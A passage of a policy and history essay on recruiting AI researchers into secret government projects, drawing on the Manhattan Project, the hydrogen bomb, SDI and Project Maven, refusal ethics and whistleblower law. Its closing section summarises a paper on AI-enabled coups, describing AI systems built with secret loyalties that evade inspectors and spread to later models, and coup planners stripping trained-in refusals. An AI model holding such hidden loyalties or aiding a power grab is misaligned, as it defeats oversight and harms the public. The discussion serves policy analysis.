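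Officials can grant clearances much faster when they want to. They have cleared political appointees within weeks or even days, and they can issue interim clearances that let people start before the investigation ends. The Institute for Law & AI suspects that agencies use interim clearances too rarely because they overestimate the risk that a recruit will fail the full check. It also warns that offices may struggle to sustain a faster pace without more staff. Expediting clearances for ten eminent scientists would therefore be far easier than doing so for a thousand.

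Several groups want the government to give experts security clearances before it needs them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) observes that days matter in a crisis, and proposes a National AI Reserve Corps whose members already have clearances. The June memorandum gave officials 120 days to start setting up something similar, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Small Wars Journal calls the idea "novel and untested", and names clearance times, intellectual property and private-sector pay as difficulties. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that the reserve has no funding or statute of its own, so the next administration could abandon it.

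Members of a reserve could keep their jobs, shares and colleagues until an emergency, which would avoid some of the drawbacks of government service. But they would have to agree to serve before knowing what the work was. They would also know trade secrets that their employers, who compete with one another, would not want them to take into a government project. And their employers might need them most during an emergency serious enough for the government to call them up.

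### Secrecy and colleagues

Many AI researchers already publish less than they once did, but they can usually tell their next employer where they have worked and roughly what they built. A secret government project might not allow that, so researchers could leave after four years with little they could show employers.

Isolation could be harder to make up for. Researchers on a classified network cannot freely use the internet or discuss a problem with a friend at another laboratory. Much practical knowledge about training large models also spreads when people move between companies. The Manhattan Project made isolation bearable by bringing many of the best physicists together in one place. A state AI laboratory could do the same only if many leading researchers joined at about the same time. Otherwise, the first few to join would cut themselves off from the people they learn from.

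A famous recruit could help solve this, as Isidor Rabi's name did in 1943. Current programs have not targeted such people. Yusuf Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (America First Policy Institute, 2026) lists low-prestige jobs, slow hiring, and low pay among the reasons AI experts avoid the government. Mahmood proposes a special hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts and a part-time Tech Force Reserve for people who want to keep their private careers.

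Job security, which helped Livermore recruit, is also harder to promise now. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) notes that Tech Force began after the government lost more than 300,000 employees in one year.

Unlike companies, the government can offer access to secret information about what foreign states and attackers are doing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Tech Force include work on testing and monitoring frontier models, partly because experts can rarely get such experience outside government. Such work might attract safety researchers who would turn down a job modernizing a payroll system.

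### Three ways to organize a project

The government could build its own laboratory, place cleared teams inside companies, or take over companies or their staff by force. Nobody has surveyed researchers about all three designs, so the table gives a rough judgment of how people would respond to each.

| Design | Whom it might attract or keep | Whom it would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Citizens drawn to public service, people who distrust private control of AI, and young researchers offered early responsibility | Most non-citizens, people waiting for valuable shares, and those who want the largest computers |
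| Cleared teams inside companies | Employees who support the work and want to keep their pay and colleagues | People who object to military work or to their employer's part in it |
| Conscription or nationalization | People who care mainly about the technical problem and would work for any owner | Objectors, foreigners who can find work abroad, and anyone rich enough to retire |

A state laboratory would give officials the most control and make its purpose clearest to recruits. It might appeal to researchers who think frontier AI is too dangerous to leave to companies competing for profit. But only a minority of CSET's respondents trusted the military, so it would matter which agency ran the laboratory. Some researchers who would refuse to work for the Pentagon might join a civilian agency with published rules on how the government could use the results.

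Such a laboratory would also need computing power. The companies own or rent most of the machines suitable for training frontier models, and the memorandum's high-security facilities are still being planned. The government could rent machines from the companies, but it would depend on the same firms it was trying to recruit from.

**Cleared teams inside companies** need far fewer people to agree to classified work. A few dozen citizens might adapt a model for classified use while thousands of other employees, including non-citizens, keep improving the general version. This design is the closest to what exists now, and it lets people keep their company shares and their colleagues.

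Contracting leaves the company in charge, which is a weakness from the government's point of view. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or alter it without approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. If officials concluded that contracts could not give them enough control, a state laboratory would look more attractive despite its recruitment problems.

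The same memorandum offers willing companies help with vetting their staff and protecting their data centers. These are sensible precautions against spies, but they could also gradually turn parts of an ordinary company into something like a secret laboratory. An engineer who joined to build a chatbot might agree to a background check, then to work in a locked building, and later to join a project they could not discuss at home. Many people would accept each step even though they would have refused the final job if a government recruiter had offered it at the start.

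**Conscription or nationalization** would meet the most resistance. The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to make a researcher stay in a job. A draft would need a new law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

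Congress could change the law, but forcing AI researchers to work would produce less than forcing Soviet physicists did. If Lev Landau had done careless work, a failed bomb test would have exposed it. Managers at an AI laboratory can measure whether a model has improved, but they cannot easily tell whether a researcher has withheld a good idea.

Nationalization would give the state a company's computers and files, but it would also remove many employees' main financial reason to stay. The government would have to compensate the owners, including employees with shares, and people who had just received several million dollars could leave. If the government also required security clearances, it would lose many of the non-citizens too.

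### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

The biggest change since the Manhattan Project is that researchers have better alternatives to government work. A physicist who turned down Los Alamos in 1943 could usually expect to do other war work for similar pay, and a young man might risk the draft. An AI researcher who turns down the government can stay in a better-paid job and work on much the same technical problem. The bomb project also offered physics that nobody could do anywhere else, whereas a state AI laboratory would have to persuade recruits that they would not be doing the same work more slowly than at the company they had left.

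The United States is also not in a general war, as it was after Pearl Harbor. Many AI researchers may worry about China, but most do not have friends at the front or relatives under enemy occupation. War Force appeals to patriotism, which many engineers do feel. But in 1943 most physicists were already doing war work, whereas today's recruiters must first persuade engineers to work for the government.

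The third difference is who owns the equipment. No company in 1942 had a plant that could make enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, so the government paid for the factories and decided who worked there. With frontier AI, companies built the equipment first. Gibbons notes that the heads of these companies also make the decisions about releasing powerful models. A government that wants to catch up has to bargain with employers as well as individual scientists.

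Some of the comparison with the Manhattan Project still holds. The few people with the unusual skills needed know one another, and many would follow a colleague they admired. They might also join out of fear of a rival, as Rotblat did. The US government could copy Oppenheimer's methods by finding a respected scientist to lead the project and letting that person recruit friends, but recreating the conditions that made people say yes would be much harder.

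### What a crisis could change

A crisis might recreate some of those conditions quickly, as the Korean War did for Hans Bethe. If China attacked Taiwan, or used AI to shut down American power stations, researchers who now ignore government recruiters might volunteer. Pay would matter less, and an employer that tried to stop them from leaving would look unpatriotic. Congress could lift salary limits within days, and it could speed up citizenship, as it did for immigrants in the armed forces during the Second World War.

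There is good reason, then, not to assume that today's weak recruitment is permanent. Bethe's answer to a survey in early 1950 would probably have been a misleading guide to what he did later. But a shock does not always send scientists into secret work. *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) compares a Chinese AI model to the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The American response to Sputnik included a new civilian space agency, NASA, and more money for science education. Both drew people toward government goals without requiring most of them to work in secret.

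Researchers' willingness to join would also depend on the kind of crisis. An attack by a foreign state would strengthen the case for building more powerful AI before the enemy did. If an American company lost control of a model and people died, many researchers might help the government contain the damage but refuse to build anything more powerful. Some would want a public inquiry rather than a secret project.

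Organizing a project takes time even when people are willing to join. Los Alamos did not open until more than a year after Pearl Harbor, and moving an AI project to a new site would also mean moving a company's data centers. In a sudden emergency, the government would probably put officials and security guards where the researchers and computers already were. Most researchers would then have to decide whether to stay in their jobs, rather than whether to accept an invitation.

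## Does refusal change what gets built?

Researchers who think about refusing a secret project, or leaving one, often hear that someone else will do the work anyway. Spelled out, this replacement argument has three premises:

1. If a scientist refuses the job, a substitute will take it.
2. The substitute will be as able, will be available in time and will be no more careless, so the project will turn out the same.
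3. Refusing is worthwhile only if it changes how the project turns out.

The conclusion is that refusing is not worthwhile.

Not everyone accepts the third premise. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part, as Norbert Wiener did, can still refuse while agreeing that someone else would take their place.

*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay by the philosopher Glover, describes a scientist who wishes his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons but does the research anyway because someone else would. Glover grants that this may be true, but a refusal can also influence other people. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, calls this effect a spiral. Recruitment to Los Alamos worked similarly. Norman Ramsey would come if Isidor Rabi did, so a refusal by one eminent physicist could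 have kept several others away from the project.

### When a substitute is not good enough

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, measures a worker's impact by comparison with whoever would otherwise have had the job. If a doctor would save ten lives a week and the next applicant would save nine, hiring the doctor saves one extra life a week. By the same reasoning, an engineer at an oil company harms the climate only if the company emits more with her than it would with her replacement. MacAskill does not use this reasoning to defend jobs such as contract killing.

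Whoever takes a refuser's place leaves a job that someone else must fill, and so on down a chain (Todd, 2012, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*). A physicist who replaced a refuser at Los Alamos in 1943 might have come from radar research, so the refusal could have weakened radar research more than the bomb project.

Suppose an engineer could finish one part of a weapon in 12 months, but she refuses. The project spends two months finding a replacement, who needs 15 months to do the work. The part is ready after 17 months instead of 12, but how much this delays the weapon depends on when the other parts are ready.

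| Everything else is ready after | Weapon finished if she accepts | Weapon finished if she refuses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Month 12 | Month 17 | 5 months |
| 15 months | Month 15 | Month 17 | 2 months |
| 20 months | Month 20 | Month 20 | None |

Even a five-month delay matters only if something important happens in the meantime. It would make little difference to a government that wants the weapon for a forty-year arms race. But Japan surrendered about a month after the first atomic test, so the same delay at Los Alamos could have changed how the war ended, for better or worse.

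### People and ideas in the hydrogen bomb

Edward Teller had no objection to nuclear weapons, but in 1944 he declined to lead the Los Alamos group doing detailed calculations for the implosion bomb. Bethe writes in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* that this was part of the reason the laboratory brought in a group of British scientists. The laboratory found able replacements in time, but one of them, the "very hardworking" Klaus Fuchs, was spying for the Soviet Union.

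In September 1951 the laboratory urged Teller to direct the theoretical design of the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test. He left because he wanted an earlier test date and thought some of the people he would be working with were not up to the job, but the test still took place on schedule.

Teller would have been harder to replace as an inventor. Bethe thought that Teller had found the new design only out of despair over the failure of the old one, and that even he might not have found it in calmer conditions. Yet Chadwick (2026) notes in *The spark of the Super* that Soviet and British scientists soon made comparable progress independently. Without Teller, the United States might have waited years for a hydrogen bomb, but other countries would probably still have built one.

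People have long disagreed about whether refusals by other scientists slowed the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reported that Teller had great difficulty recruiting in the year after President Truman's January 1950 order, and that twelve leading physicists had publicly opposed using such a weapon. Bethe answered that the Theoretical Division had grown by more than half during 1950. Both accounts may be right, because eminent physicists could have stayed away while younger ones joined.

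More recruits would not have helped much in 1950 if they had worked on the wrong design. Bethe told the 1954 hearing (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*) that there had been no delay, since there was no clear technical program to follow when Truman gave the order. A history Bethe wrote in 1952, described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), showed that nearly every important assumption about the design had proved wrong within months. Bethe was defending friends and had at first refused to join the project himself, but the calculations that ruled out the old design do not depend on his account.

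The years before 1950 are less clear. Fitzpatrick (1999), in *The Super, The System, and Its Critical Problems*, the conclusion of a dissertation on the project, finds that a shortage of full-time theorists slowed all the theoretical work on the old design. She links the shortage to the lack of housing at Los Alamos. The mathematician John von Neumann thought people could do the main calculation by hand, but it would have taken a hundred or more of them several years. With enough staff, the laboratory might have discovered sooner that the design would fail and started looking for another, though nobody can say whether it would have found one. Fitzpatrick doubts that it makes sense to call the bomb "delayed," because there is no normal time for inventing such a thing.

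The postwar departures delayed improvements to the atomic bomb. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, an earlier chapter of the dissertation, cites a former weapons designer who said that the laboratory postponed a series of tests planned for 1947 until 1948 because it had too few people. Most of those who left were not protesting, but their absence shows that a large refusal might slow work for a year or two, before universities could train replacements.

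### The petition and the pledge

Leo Szilard's petition of July 1945 did not reach Truman. According to the Nuclear Museum, it went to Arthur Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and then to General Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret. Groves was looking for ways to act against Szilard while the petition was still circulating. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces his letter asking Winston Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with Szilard.

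We do not know what Truman would have done if he had read the petition. His advisers had already recommended using the bomb, and the petition did not ask him to rule that out. The signers also had little to bargain with, because by July 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of what the first bombs needed. A strike in 1943 would have threatened the project much more, but most of the scientists then feared Germany and wanted the bomb.

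The pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) did not leave the program without researchers, since thousands had asked about its grants. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less money than President Reagan requested. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel, whose members had access to secret material, concluded that it would take at least another decade of research to learn whether lasers and particle beams could defend against missiles. In 1991, before the Soviet Union collapsed, President George H. W. Bush cut the plan back to cover small attacks. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the program and turned it mainly toward defense against shorter-range missiles.

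Technical failure, cost and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain why SDI shrank. The pledge may have made members of Congress more skeptical, but they were hearing the same criticisms from other experts, and nobody has separated the pledge's effect from that of the other experts.

### Maven after Google

Project Maven's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, badly wanted Google to work on the project. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, says Cukor had tried DeepMind and Google Brain before turning to Google's cloud business. When Google decided to leave, he flew to see Palantir, a data-analysis company he had worked with in Afghanistan. Over about six months, Palantir built a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System, which shows commanders intelligence from many sources on one screen.

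Google's software for Maven remained in use after the company's contract ended. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, explains that another company maintained the algorithms after 2019, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work.

Other large companies also stepped in. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* reports subcontracts worth $30 million for Microsoft, beginning in 2019, and $20 million for Amazon, beginning in 2020. Jack Poulson, the researcher who found these subcontracts, linked them to Maven through other subcontracts under the same deals. But in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, he cautions that public records do not show what Microsoft and Amazon went on to do. He also questions the common story that Palantir and the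 weapons company Anduril simply took over from Google.

Maven is now much larger than the $9 million contract that Google's employees opposed. In 2024 a five-year contract extended it to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, under a contract with a ceiling above $1 billion. A Pentagon official said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. In December Poland bought the system for roughly $300 million (Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

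The protest may still have slowed Maven in its first years. One member of the Maven team thinks it did, and he blames the delay for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Maven played no part in the strike, but he believes better software would have prevented it. Kraus reports this without endorsing it. Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, so even a faster project might not have saved anyone. The claim still shows that people who want a program to succeed may also think refusal has consequences.

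Google's departure from Maven had a clearer effect on who built the system than on whether the military got one. Google's staff had argued about military work, and the protests that led the company to leave made room for Palantir, which had sued the Army for the chance to do more such work. Palantir's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, and a team member told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life".

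Manson found that one applicant to Maven gave "I want to reduce the non-American population" as his reason for applying, and that the team offered him a job. One recruit is not enough to show whether the new workforce was also less scrupulous, and he may have arrived before Google left, since Kraus places him in the project's early days.

The refusal also alarmed the Pentagon. The Center for Public Integrity obtained internal documents that showed officials struggling to win over Silicon Valley. Tech Inquiry, which studies government contracts, concluded that the officials had "dramatically overreacted", given how many other large technology companies were selling to the military. Since then, according to Manson, many companies have let employees who object to military work move to other work. This respects their consciences but also gives them less reason to organize.

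### The case for staying

People who stay can sometimes change the work. Andrei Sakharov reduced the fallout from the largest Soviet test, which he could not have done from a university. MacAskill's comparison also favors staying when the likely replacement is careless. For example, if someone who tests an AI model for dangerous behavior resigns and a less demanding tester takes over, everyone is less safe.

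Insiders also know what a program is doing, and researchers who leave can lose access to that information. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on principle and learned from the BBC that the United States had used the bomb.

The usual argument against resigning is Albert Hirschman's point that protest inside an organization weakens when the people who object most leave first. But managers have little reason to give way to an objector who will stay regardless. An employee who does useful safety work may also make a harmful project look respectable. Sofia Liguori came to think this about her own work at DeepMind.

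Staying in a program to influence it makes most sense for people who are hard to replace, have a real say in decisions, and would leave if they lost that say. They also need someone they can report problems to.

### Whom a cleared employee may tell

An American with a security clearance may not take secret information to a newspaper, even to expose serious wrongdoing. The law allows them to take it to certain officials, usually starting with their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. Most federal employees outside the intelligence agencies can also go to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation, and in some cases to Congress.

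Since 1998, employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies have had a procedure for taking complaints to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee may contact the committees directly after notifying the agency head and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

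This procedure covers serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress, but expressly excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A researcher could use it to report that a secret AI project was illegally spying on Americans, but not to object that a lawful autonomous weapon was a terrible mistake. Many of the objections in this history have been of the second kind.

Federal law forbids agencies to punish people for using these channels, including by revoking their clearances, and also protects many contractors' employees. But since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have generally not reviewed the reasons for revoking a clearance. An employee who suspects retaliation must mostly rely on appeals inside the government. Inspectors general are not fully independent of the government, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them. The procedure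 can also stall, as it did in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible.

Employees of AI companies who have no clearance need different protection, because a dangerous decision may not break any law. Since January 2026 California has protected employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers more broadly and across the country. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. Neither measure permits anyone to publish secrets.

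### When AI can do the work

Every program in this history needed large numbers of people to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the need for cooperation has limited abuses of power more generally. Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and enough refusals can stop them. In August 1991, for example, a Soviet coup collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

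AI that could do these people's jobs would remove the need for their cooperation, and a single executive or head of government might then be able to do what once took thousands of willing people. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Developers could build in secret loyalties that inspectors fail to notice, and the systems might pass these on to later models they help build. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves, especially if AI took over AI research and their lead grew quickly.

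The argument applies to secret research. In 1943 Rabi and his colleagues could demand a civilian laboratory because Oppenheimer needed physicists to build a bomb. A director whose researchers were mostly AI systems would not have to negotiate with them.

AI can already do part of researchers' work. It writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, does a growing share of their research, and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The change has been fast. In August 2025, more than half of the engineers and researchers surveyed at Anthropic could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to AI, according to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). But Anthropic still pays its staff highly, which suggests that AI cannot yet replace them.

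Human refusal is a weaker check on a research project than on a coup. A weapons program usually has months to replace people who refuse, and both the Soviet bomb and the Pentagon's Project Maven went ahead despite refusals. A general whose troops will not fire on a crowd may have only minutes to find others who will. Losing the check of human refusal would therefore matter more for coups, even if it was never much of a limit on weapons research.

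AI systems might also refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend training them not to help with coups and letting independent experts check them for hidden loyalties. This could work well if several groups oversee the training, but it would fail if the people planning a coup controlled the training, because they could remove the refusals.

Even if research is automated, the people who make chips, run power stations and own data centers could still refuse. Harper quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as calling computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers. The Pentagon has asked Congress to pay for government-owned ones. These would make it less dependent on companies that might refuse, though it would still need Congress to approve the money.

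Before AI can do all the research, the few people it cannot replace may become more powerful, because the whole project would stall without them. But a government that needs thirty researchers instead of three thousand can look for people who have no doubts, rather than having to take some who do and might object later.
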